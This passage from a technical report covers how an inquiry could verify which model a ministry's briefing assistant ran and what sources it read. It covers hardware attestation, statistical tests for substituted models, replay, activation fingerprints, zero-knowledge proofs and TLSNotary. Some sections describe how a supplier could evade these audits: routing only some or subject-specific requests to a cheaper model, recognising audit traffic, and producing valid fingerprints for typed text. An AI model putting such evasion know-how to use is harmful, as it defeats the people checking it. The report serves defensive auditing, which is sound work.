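All these methods assume that the organisation with custody is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can get at the organisation's own machines. Certificates that the ministry signed for its own servers would not reassure anyone investigating the ministry. The ministry could instead keep the server in a data centre run by an independent body and have that body sign the certificates.

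### What a stolen key does to attestations on file

Suppose the ministry's assistant runs on an Intel server, and the ministry has saved a genuine attestation from the steel-pipe briefing on 10 February. On 3 March somebody extracts the server's key and can now make another attestation for 10 February that lists different software. Both attestations would have valid signatures, so an investigator could not tell from the signatures which one is real.

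Unlike journald's sealing key, which changes every 15 minutes, an attestation key normally lasts until the next security update, which may be months away. One stolen key can therefore cast doubt on months of attestations.

An outside timestamp can remove that doubt. If the ministry put the attestation's hash in a witnessed log on 10 February, nobody could have forged the attestation with a key stolen on 3 March. If the ministry logged the hash on 20 March, or not at all, the attestation proves very little by itself. The ministry should log the attestation together with the hash of the answer, because a timestamped attestation alone would not show which briefing it belonged to.

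An investigator can usually trace a forged Intel attestation to one processor, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. If the ministry had twenty servers and someone stole one server's key, the investigator could still rely on attestations from the other nineteen. The Nvidia result is more troubling, because the researchers passed off a genuine attestation from one computer as another's.

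Revoking the key stops clients from trusting new attestations. But a program that checks the February attestation against today's revocation list may reject it too, even though it was valid when the hardware signed it. The ministry should therefore save the maker's certificates and the revocation list from the day of each briefing, and log their hashes.

As with journald's seals, these precautions depend on knowing roughly when the key was stolen, and a thief with physical access may leave no trace. If the ministry's own staff took the key before the assistant went into service, every attestation on file could be false and still have a correct timestamp. An investigator would then have to look for signs of a different model in the answers.

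## Detecting a substituted model from its outputs

Many suppliers provide no attestation about their servers. The customer gets an answer and a model name, and can check whether the named model is the one responding only by examining its answers.

Some resellers seem to substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each sold as one named model, at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to set questions with those of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions right through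 Google, but about 37 per cent through the resellers.

The low scores alone do not prove substitution, because an unstable service can also give bad answers. Zhang and colleagues treat even a fingerprint match to a different model as supporting evidence rather than proof. A ministry would probably not knowingly buy from such a reseller, but a contractor that built its briefing assistant might.

### Comparing two sets of answers

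Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treated the problem as a statistical test. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the claimed model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the service gives it. The hypothesis to test is that the supplier is honest:

$$H_0: \; Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x) \text{ for every } x \text{ and } y$$

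A test can wrongly flag an honest supplier or miss a dishonest one. Statisticians usually allow the first error in 5 per cent of tests on honest suppliers. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real substitution.

Asking a model its name cannot distinguish a full-size model from a quantised copy, because both output the same name. A supplier can also instruct a substitute to output the approved model's name. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copies, but the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

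A better method is the two-sample test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor puts the same questions several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two answers from the trusted copy, $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the service, and $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same question are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy agree at 30 positions, two from the service also agree at 30, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the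 service at only 24. The distance is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12, whereas it would be close to zero if the models were the same.

To test whether a distance of 12 could easily arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a distance of 12 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the supplier is honest.

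With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored at 16 bits instead of 32. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one set of questions, its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

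Together.ai's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so readers can repeat the audit, although the services have probably changed since 2024.

### When only some questions go to the substitute

A supplier can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when the substitute handled 20 per cent of requests, the power of the two-sample test fell to about 0.05, meaning that it detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag an honest supplier about as often.

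The two-sample test also requires sending each question several times, which a supplier might notice. A supplier that recognised an audit could send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that requires sending each question only once.

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary-looking questions to the service and keeps one answer to each.
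2. A trusted copy of the model answers each question 100 times.
3. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be.
4. For each question, the auditor works out what fraction of the 100 trusted answers scored lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the models are the same, the service's answer is one more draw from the same source, so the 100 fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, something is different.

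Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power as the share of requests going to the substitute rose from none to all. Against a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B, their test averaged 0.39 and the two-sample test 0.21. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral 7B, every test they tried averaged below 0.1. A supplier that saves money by replacing a 16-bit model with an 8-bit copy may therefore escape detection, although the copy's answers may also be very close to the original's.

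An inquiry should read the answers as well as the score, because the two-sample test can raise a false alarm. When the researchers checked live services, the test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B as different every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one place. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it only 21 per cent of the time.

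Averages over random routing may also flatter these tests, because a supplier or an attacker could route by subject. Suppose that questions on steel tariffs make up 2 per cent of the ministry's traffic, or eight a day, and that all of them go to a substitute. If an auditor picks 50 of the ministry's questions at random, the probability that none is about steel tariffs is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

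So more than a third of such audits would miss the subject. The auditor would need 149 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on the subject, and a single odd answer among 149 would hardly change the result of any of these tests. An auditor who already suspects the steel-pipe briefing should instead ask 50 questions about steel tariffs, all of which would go to the substitute. In a routine check, the auditor could test each of the ministry's main subjects separately.

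### Using the token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. The text shows only the token it produced. If a service also returns the probabilities, usually as logarithms, an auditor can see small changes that don't show in the text. Cai and colleagues got better results this way than from text alone, but many services return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or for none. They were more pessimistic in a later version of the paper, because the same model gives slightly different probabilities from one run to the next.

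*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor repeatedly sends a one-token prompt, asks for one token back, and compares the average log probabilities with earlier averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between runs. In tests, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning and cost much less than other methods.

This is practical to run every hour, but it detects only changes. If the supplier used a substitute from the first day, the averages would stay the same, so the ministry would need to compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model at least once. A log of hourly results would then help an inquiry date a later substitution and decide which briefings to recheck.

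### Auditing a relay for a few cents

The methods that Gao and Zhu tested on live services relied on trusted copies of open-weight models, but many departments use closed models, which they cannot run themselves. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead compared a service with the developer's official service. They designed their test for relays, companies that pass requests on to many models.

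The auditor asks the model five questions, each requiring a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random favour some options over others, and the favoured options differ from model to model. An official service might pick the number 7 in 30 answers out of 50, while a relay that claims to offer the same model picks it in 12. The auditor collects 1,000 official answers to each question once, then 50 answers to each from the relay, for a total of 250 requests per audit. For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of counts could plausibly come from the same source. The auditor combines the five results so that one very strong result can outweigh four weak ones.

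Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with each model standing in for each of the others. That made 240 substitutions, and they ran 1,000 audits of each. They report detailed error rates for four of the claimed models:

| Claimed model | Correct decisions with 50 requests | Correct decisions with 250 requests | Cost of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
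| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Close to 100% | Over 99.5% | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Close to 100% | Over 99.5% | $0.035 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.5% | Over 99.5% | $0.014 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 97.8% | Over 99.5% | $0.003 |

The official answers cost between 6 and 96 cents to collect, and the auditor can reuse them.

The percentages are a poor guide to the false-alarm rate, because each is an average over 16 cases and only one of those is an honest relay. A test that scores 99.5 per cent could still raise a false alarm in 8 per cent of honest audits. The researchers aimed for 5 per cent. At that rate, a ministry that audited an honest supplier every week would get two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat any failed audit before accusing the supplier.

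A change in settings can also cause a false alarm. Adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the amount of randomness sometimes made a service fail when its model had not been substituted. Each of four moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99 per cent of audits. An auditor who tested the ministry's assistant through its normal screen would have the same problem, because the assistant adds its standing instructions and eight retrieved passages to every question. The auditor has to query the model's service directly, with the settings used for the official answers.

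Miao and colleagues also simulated relays that sent a fixed share of requests to a substitute model, and estimated that share from the answers. When half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and below two with 500.

They did not audit any commercial relays, however, and acknowledge that a relay might recognise the audit, which seems quite likely if it receives 250 requests in a row for a random letter or colour. The questions also can't detect routing by subject, because none of them is about steel.

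### Testing a service and testing its old answers

All these tests examine a service as it runs on the day of the test. If the steel-pipe inquiry opens six weeks after the briefing, a pass shows only that the supplier is running the right model now, perhaps because it heard about the inquiry. A failure might be due to an upgrade the week before the test. Live tests help an inquiry mainly if the ministry ran them regularly and recorded the results in a witnessed log at the time.

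An auditor could instead test the stored answers. The two-sample test won't work on them because it needs several answers to the same question, and the ministry normally has one. The relay test won't work either because it needs answers to its own five questions. The test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per question, so an auditor could probably apply it to the ministry's run records, although it was designed for live services. At eight questions a day on steel tariffs, the ministry would have 100 answers in 13 working days. If the records contain the model's settings and the full text it received, the auditor could have a trusted copy of the model answer each question 100 times, then check whether the stored answers look typical. This would catch a substitute that handled only questions on steel tariffs.

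The test would not identify which model wrote the ten o'clock answer, because its result applies to all 100 answers as a group. It also requires a trusted copy of the model, so only Anthropic could run it on the Claude model that DBT used in Redbox.

### Recomputing the answer

Checking a single stored answer requires a more exact method. A language model calculates its output, and its random choices come from a random number generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the run record contains the seed, the settings, the exact input text and a hash of the weights, an auditor who has those weights can repeat the calculation, which is called replay.

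Most current serving software picks each token as follows. The model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, generated from the seed and multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here is an invented example, with the temperature at 1, for the point in the steel-pipe answer where the model has to give the figure:

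| Machine | Total for "15" | Total for "5" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's server, approved model | 4.00 + 0.30 = 4.30 | 3.20 + 0.90 = 4.10 | 15 |
| Auditor's machine, approved model | 3.99 + 0.30 = 4.29 | 3.21 + 0.90 = 4.11 | 15 |
| Any machine, 4-bit copy | 3.80 + 0.30 = 4.10 | 3.40 + 0.90 = 4.30 | 5 |

The random numbers are the same in every row because the seed is the same. The model's scores differ slightly between the first two machines because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is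 handling.

These small differences can change a token when two totals are close, and every later token may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with all random choice switched off and produced 80 different answers. So an auditor who reran the steel-pipe question and got a different answer would learn very little about whether the model had been substituted.

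The simplest remedy is to use existing software that always adds numbers in the same order, so it gives exactly the same result each time on the same type of machine. If the ministry runs its own open-weight model, it could use this software and keep a spare server of the same type for replays. If a replay didn't match the record exactly, the ministry would know that something was different. A commercial supplier with several types of processor can't offer exact replays as easily.

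### Allowing for differences between machines

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR for suppliers of that kind. The auditor's software reads the recorded answer instead of generating a new one, and at each position calculates which token it would have generated next from the recorded text up to that point. One mismatch therefore does not affect the comparisons after it. Reading the answer this way is also three to five times faster than generating it.

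If the recorded token differs from the auditor's choice, the score for that position is the gap between their totals. Suppose the ministry's server had secretly run the 4-bit copy and recorded "5". The auditor would choose "15", which has a total of 4.29 against 4.11 for "5", so the gap would be 0.18. A single gap that small could come from rounding, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from various types of machine that ran the declared model.

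Machines running the declared model matched on more than 98 per cent of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the machines differed. For one model, a slight increase in temperature was hard to distinguish from the normal differences between two types of Nvidia processor.

The steel-pipe answer may be shorter than 300 tokens, so an auditor might have to combine it with other answers from the same morning. If the server used a substitute model only for that one answer, the evidence could be too weak to prove the substitution.

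Replay can also expose an edited record. If the retrieved passages clearly gave the duty as 15 per cent, the approved model would assign "15" a much higher probability than "5", and a record changed to "5" would show a very large gap at that position. In the invented example, where the two figures were almost equally probable, the same edit would leave a gap of about 0.2 and look like rounding error.

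Somebody at the ministry who could choose the seed could rerun the approved model until it gave a particular wrong figure. If the model gave that figure in one run out of ten, this would take about ten attempts, and the record would replay perfectly. An outside party could prevent this by setting a starting value each morning, from which the software would derive the seed for each numbered question.

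### Fingerprints of the calculation

Another approach is to save evidence while the model runs. *TOPLOC*, a method published in January 2025, records a compact summary of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. The summary keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. An auditor later runs the approved model over the same text and checks whether the resulting numbers are close enough to the recorded ones. According to the paper, the summary takes less than a thousandth of the storage needed for the full activations. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues report that *TOPLOC*'s fixed threshold fails for smaller changes such as quantisation, so the perfect score evidently depends on which changes were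 tested.

The method has worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model with help from computers it had no reason to trust. Each computer generated text and sent a TOPLOC summary with it. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and the project could save more time by checking a random sample. The project rewarded the computers' owners for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and the owners could not tell which batches it would check. A ministry could write similar terms into a contract, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the savings from a cheaper model.

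Karvonen and colleagues also designed their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens, so even the shortest briefing would be long enough to test. Fingerprints of this kind typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token. If the ministry's answers averaged 300 tokens, a day's fingerprints would take at most 2.4 megabytes.

A serious weakness of activation fingerprints as evidence is that they show the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Somebody could type a briefing that gives the duty as 15 per cent, run the approved model over it and save a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is much harder to fool this way, because the typed words would have to be the ones the model would have chosen with the recorded seed. The ministry should therefore record the seed even if its supplier provides fingerprints.

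### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Replay and activation fingerprints both require an auditor who has the model's weights. The developer of a closed model will not share them, and an inquiry may not want to rely on the developer's own replay. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that the committed weights produce a particular answer from a particular text. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check requires no rounding tolerance or trusted hardware.

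Generating these proofs is still very slow. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. By November 2025, the models were much larger, but the times were similar. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) for each token from Llama 2 7B. Another system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove one step of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, after taking 986 seconds to compute the commitment.

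At 44 minutes per token, a 300-token briefing would take about nine days to prove. Proving one day's 400 answers from the ministry would take roughly ten years on the same equipment, so routine proofs are not feasible. But an inquiry might need a proof of only one answer, and could wait nine days for it. This would require the developer to have published its commitment before the briefing, and the ministry to have kept the exact input, settings and seed. The larger obstacle is model size, since the closed models that departments use probably have far more than 7 billion weights.

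Such a proof would show that the approved model gives the recorded answer to the recorded input. It would not show what the server ran at ten o'clock, because the developer could make the proof months later. The recorded input includes the eight retrieved passages, and the proof would still be valid if somebody had invented one of them and attributed it to a real website.

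## Proving what a web page said: archive.today and signed alternatives

People often show what a web page used to contain by linking to a copy in a web archive. One popular archive, archive.today, saves any page a user submits and held about 500 million pages by 2021. Nobody has established who runs it. English Wikipedia linked to it almost 700,000 times, but in February 2026 Wikipedia's editors decided to remove those links, partly because the archive's operator had apparently rewritten some of the saved pages.

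The dispute began with a 2023 post on Jani Patokallio's blog, Gyrovague, about who might be behind archive.today. From about 11 January 2026, the archive's CAPTCHA page made visitors' browsers send requests to the blog about three times a second, in an apparent attempt to overload it. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that Wikipedia editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the archive. Evidence of altered pages emerged on 18 February, and two days later the editors closed the discussion and decided to abandon the archive.

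Some saved blog posts contained the name "Nora", an alias the operator had used in the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* reports that somebody replaced it with Patokallio's name, which made it look as if he had written comments there. The operator soon changed the pages back, so anyone who opened them afterwards would have seen nothing wrong, but a Wikipedia editor had posted links to archived copies of the altered versions, presumably held elsewhere.

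The operator seems never to have explained the edits. Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* is Patokallio's own account, so it gives only one side of the dispute. He writes that the operator emailed him in January asking him to take the post down for a few months because other media were misquoting it. In June the operator apparently accused Wikipedia of using the discussion to generate publicity while continuing to exploit a free service. On 15 June Wikipedia blocked links to the archive in all its language editions.

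### Why one copy is weak evidence

One editor objected that nobody had shown any tampering beyond this one unusual case. That may well be right, and nearly all of the 500 million pages are probably untouched, but a reader can't tell which ones are.

Suppose the ministry's assistant fetched a page from a trade website that listed the duty on steel pipe as 15 per cent. The page now lists it as 5 per cent, and the only old copy is in an archive with an anonymous operator. The website's owner claims that the archive changed the figure. The inquiry can't tell from the copy whether this is true, because an altered page and a genuine one look the same. A copy saved by the ministry would have the same weakness, and the ministry would have more reason than the archive to want a particular figure in it.

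A single holder can also delete the evidence. In June an anonymous Wikipedia user, whom Patokallio suspects of being the operator, threatened to delete every saved page that Wikipedia linked to. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that editors could not replace 15 per cent of the links, which would be about 104,000.

Two copies from unconnected archives are much better evidence than one, because both archives would have to make the same change. But second copies are getting harder to find. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that news publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, have been blocking the Internet Archive, the largest web archive, for fear that AI companies will take training data from it. The Internet Archive also lets a site's owner remove old copies, so a publisher who regrets a false figure can remove both the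 page and its archived copy.

### Signed archives and timestamps

An archive can make its own later edits detectable by sealing each page at capture. Several archiving tools already do this with the WACZ file format, which builds on WARC, the standard format for web archives. WARC stores a server's responses as they arrived.

1. The software records every response that the server sends for the page, including text, images and scripts.
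2. It hashes each of the resulting files and lists the hashes.
3. The archive signs the hash of that list with its private key.
4. An outside timestamping service adds the date and time and signs the result.

Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hashes and check both signatures. If somebody has changed one name in one blog post, the check fails.

archive.today works differently. It doesn't store pages in WARC format, and it converts them as it saves them, for instance by freezing the parts that a script would normally update. It also offers no downloads of pages saved since November 2019, so a user can't easily keep an exact copy as evidence.

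Archive.today could still have published a hash of each saved page. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 500 million pages would take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If a few libraries had held that list before February 2026, Wikipedia's editors could have checked the disputed posts against it. They could also have tested a large random sample of other pages, which would have answered the objection about a single case. Both checks would have required the archive to let people download the exact files it had hashed.

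The ministry should do the same with the pages its assistant fetches, by putting their hashes in its witnessed log as they arrive. But a seal only reveals changes made after it is applied. An archive could insert Patokallio's name into its copy of a blog post and then sign and timestamp the false version, and a ministry could falsify a tariff page in the same way. Preventing this requires evidence that the words came from the website.

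### Why a secure connection proves nothing to anyone else

Most websites now use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS gives the reader good evidence that a page came from the named site and that nobody changed it on the way. But saving that evidence doesn't let the reader prove to an inquiry what the page said.

When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and a temporary public key that it has signed. The browser sends back its own temporary public key. Each side uses the two keys to compute the same secret, then derives the same session keys from it. They use the session keys to encrypt everything that follows and to add a tag to each piece of data. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, as with the tags in Schneier and Kelsey's sealed logs.

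The site's signature covers only the opening exchange. The page arrives later, protected only by tags, and the reader holds the keys that make them. Somebody at the ministry could therefore connect to the real trade website, keep the genuine opening exchange, write a page that gives the duty as 15 per cent, and encrypt and tag it with the session keys. An inquiry that examined the saved session would find a real certificate, a real signature and valid tags, so only the reader could know whether the page was forged.

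### Splitting the key with a notary

The remedy is to keep the reader from ever holding the whole key. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) explains the best-known method, TLSNotary, in which a third party called the notary helps run the connection but cannot read the page. The website needs no new software, and the connection looks like an ordinary visit.

The split starts with the temporary keys. Each party picks a secret number: $s$ for the website, $c$ for the client (here the ministry's assistant) and $n$ for the notary. A public key is the secret number multiplied by a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the secret number. The website's public key is $S = sG$. The client adds its own public key to the notary's and sends the sum to the website as if it were a single key. The website multiplies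 this sum by its own secret, and the result is

$$s(cG + nG) = cS + nS$$

The client can compute $cS$ and the notary can compute $nS$, but neither can compute the total alone. An example with ordinary numbers, which would give no security, illustrates why the two sides agree. Suppose $G$ is 2 and the secrets are 5 for the website, 3 for the client and 4 for the notary. The website's public key $S$ is 5 × 2 = 10. The client sends 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14, and the website computes 5 × 14 = 70. The client computes 3 × 10 = 30 and the notary computes 4 × 10 = 40, which also add up to 70.

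On a real curve, the secret is the horizontal coordinate of the combined point. If the client's point is $(x_C, y_C)$ and the notary's is $(x_N, y_N)$, that coordinate depends on the slope $\lambda$ of the line through the two points:

$$\lambda = \frac{y_C - y_N}{x_C - x_N}, \qquad x = \lambda^2 - (x_C + x_N)$$

The two run a protocol that lets them compute the formula without showing each other their points. Each ends up with one number, and the two numbers add up to $x$. The rest of the session goes as follows.

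1. The client and the notary turn their numbers into two shares of each session key, $k_C$ and $k_N$.
2. To send the request, they jointly encrypt it. Each block of text $p$ becomes $\mathrm{Enc}(k_C \oplus k_N, i) \oplus p$, where $i$ is a counter and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits. They use a garbled circuit, a technique that lets two parties compute a result together while each keeps its input secret. They compute the tag jointly as well.
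3. When the page arrives, they check its tag together and then decrypt it so that only the client sees the text.
4. The client gives the notary a commitment to the text, like a model developer's commitment to its weights, and the notary signs it.
5. After the connection has closed, the notary reveals its key share so that the client can check that it followed the rules.
6. Later, the client shows an inquiry the page, or only part of it. The inquiry checks the text against the signed commitment and checks the website's certificate.

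The ministry can no longer forge the page, because during the session it couldn't make a valid tag without the notary's help. It can also hide parts of the exchange, such as a password, which helps with pages behind a login. But a dishonest ministry could use this to hide words that change the page's meaning. If a page read "The duty on steel pipe was 15 per cent until 2019", the ministry could reveal everything except the last two words. An inquiry should ask for the whole text of the page and accept gaps only in the login details.

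### What the inquiry has to trust

Kalka and Kirejczyk point out that anyone who relies on the signed proof must trust the notary completely. If the notary gave the ministry its key share during the session, the ministry would have the whole key and could forge any page. A proof from a notary run by the ministry or its contractor is therefore worthless as evidence. The inquiry could avoid this problem by acting as the notary itself, but it would have to take part when the assistant fetched the page, and inquiries open weeks later.

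*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to reduce the need to trust the notary. An independent organisation can run it, as the Ethereum Foundation does with a public one, or several organisations can share the role. The notary can also run inside a trusted execution environment, although TEE.fail showed that somebody with access to the machine can defeat its protections. The ministry could also fetch important pages twice, through two unconnected notaries, so that a forgery would need the help of both.

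The inquiry also relies on the certificate. Somebody with an unauthorised certificate for the trade website, like the twelve that Fina issued for 1.1.1.1, could imitate the site and obtain a valid proof from the imitation. The ministry should keep the certificate with the proof, and the inquiry should ask the real site's owner whether they recognise the certificate.

Even a genuine proof covers only what the server sent to one client in one session. Many pages load their figures from a second server after the page opens, and that exchange needs its own proof. In 2024 the TLSNotary software supported only TLS 1.2, so it couldn't connect to a site that had dropped that version. Its developers planned to add the newer TLS 1.3.

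### What it costs

Grigor and colleagues, who were looking for ways to check AI agents running on somebody else's computer, found that notarised connections took two to five times as long as direct ones, and typically less than three times. The slowdown depends on how much data passes through the connection. If the ministry's assistant fetched eight web pages for each answer, one after another, at 0.4 seconds each, the total would rise from 3.2 seconds to between 6.4 and 16. That would be acceptable with one question every 90 seconds. But the measurements were for calls to online services such as language models. A short web page may be slowed by a larger factor, because the joint opening exchange takes about as long for a small page as for a large one.

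The ministry could also send its requests through a proxy, a machine that fetches the page and signs what it received. Grigor and colleagues found almost no overhead when the proxy ran in a trusted execution environment. Because the proxy receives everything in plain text, they recommend it for public or low-sensitivity data, such as price feeds. A tariff table is public, but a trade negotiator might not want anyone to know which tables the ministry was reading. TLSNotary hides both the contents of the page and the identity of the site from the notary.

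The ministry could ask a national archive to save a copy of a public page at the same moment, at little cost and without cryptography, but the copy would only show what the website sent to the archive. A website can recognise its visitors and show them different things. An attacker who wanted to mislead the assistant could give it a page with the figure 15 and give everybody else, including the archive, a page with the figure 5. An inquiry would probably trust the archive, so an honest ministry would look like a forger. A proof from the assistant's own connection would show what the assistant received, and comparing it with the archive's copy would reveal that the website had sent different pages.

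Notarised connections can cover the model as well as its sources. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that had a notarised proof of each exchange with a commercial language model, and they used a proxy to attest to the market prices. A department like DBT, which used a remote model for Redbox, could show this way that the supplier's server returned the 15 per cent in reply to this request. It could not show which weights the supplier had run, because the method depends on the supplier being honest.

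### Credentials signed by the publisher

None of this would be necessary if websites signed their own pages. The most prominent standard for signed content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed records are called content credentials. Spoczynski and colleagues, who borrowed from the standard for their records of how a model was made, say it arose from worries about deepfakes and manipulated media.

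The software that creates or edits a file writes a manifest, which contains a hash of the content and claims about the file, such as when somebody took a photograph and how they edited it. Whoever controls the software's signing key signs the manifest. This might be the camera's maker for an original photograph, or the newspaper for the published version. When somebody edits the file with software that supports the standard, the new manifest refers to the old one. The checking program confirms that the hash matches and looks up the signer's certificate in a list of trusted issuers. As with signed models, a valid signature is only useful to an investigator who knows whose signature to expect.

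A picture or a PDF can hold a manifest inside the file, but plain text has no built-in place for one. The publisher can keep the manifest in a separate file or, with recent versions of the standard, hide it in the text as a run of invisible characters. Neither method suits an advisory pipeline very well. Software that prepares documents for retrieval often removes unusual characters, and it cuts each document into chunks. The publisher's hash covers the whole article, so it won't match the chunk that the model read. To use the credential, the ministry would have to keep the complete original, check its signature, and show that the passage appears in it.

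Removing a credential is also easy. Many social networks and messaging services drop a picture's metadata when they compress it, usually without meaning any harm, which leaves an ordinary unsigned file. Some publishers keep a copy of the manifest in a database and find it again using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, but this works much better for pictures than for a few sentences of text. An attacker who changes a figure in a signed article from 5 per cent to 15 can therefore publish the altered text without a manifest instead of forging one.

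A missing credential would be suspicious only if readers expected to find one, as browsers check for timestamps on certificates. Readers are a long way from expecting credentials on text. According to Spoczynski and colleagues, the standard first caught on in photography and journalism. Most text on the web still carries no credentials, so if the ministry accepted only signed passages, its assistant would have very little text to use. The standard would be more useful in a narrow field, for instance if customs authorities agreed to sign their tariff tables.

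### Keeping the text as well as the hash

Whichever method the ministry uses, it has to store something for each of the 3,200 passages its assistant retrieves daily. Patokallio put the average web page at well over 2 megabytes in 2023, so the last row is a low estimate.

| What the ministry keeps | Size of each | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the passage | 32 bytes | About 100 kB | 37 MB |
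| Text of the passage | 2 kB | 6.4 MB | 2.3 GB |
| Whole web page with images | 2 MB | 6.4 GB | 2.3 TB |

Keeping only the hashes would save space, since a year of them takes up about as much as a few photographs, but an inquiry could use them only to confirm passages it already had. If the trade website had since rewritten its page, comparing hashes would show that the new text differs from what the assistant read. It wouldn't show what the old text was or whether the difference matters, because even a deleted space changes the hash.

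There is one exception, which hurts the ministry as often as it helps. If an inquiry knows that the passage read "The duty on steel pipe is ... per cent" and lacks only the figure, it can hash the sentence with every figure from 0.0 to 100.0 and see which of the 1,001 versions matches the recorded hash. A computer would do this in a fraction of a second. Anybody else who sees the published hashes can recover short, predictable passages from confidential documents in the same way. The ministry can prevent this by adding a long random number to each passage before hashing it. It then has to keep that number with the text, because the hash is useless without it.

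So the ministry should keep the text. At 2.3 gigabytes a year, ten years of passages would fit on a memory stick. The ministry could save more space by storing each passage only once, even when many answers use it. Each run record would then need only the passage's hash to identify it. A single copy held by the ministry would be weak for the same reason as a single archive's copy, so a second institution should hold another, encrypted if necessary.

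The stored text must be exactly what the model received, including any extraction errors. If software dropped a decimal point and turned 1.5 per cent into 15, a copy of the original page alone would not show the error. For passages from the web, the ministry should also keep the server's original response, because the notary's proof applies to that response and not to the extracted text. Keeping responses without their images would save most of the space in the table's last row.

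Passages from the ministry's own index need slightly different treatment, since no website sent them on the day. The ministry can hash each document when it enters the index and record who added it. An investigator could then show whether a passage came from a document that had been in the index since March or from one added the evening before the briefing.

### A genuine page with a false figure

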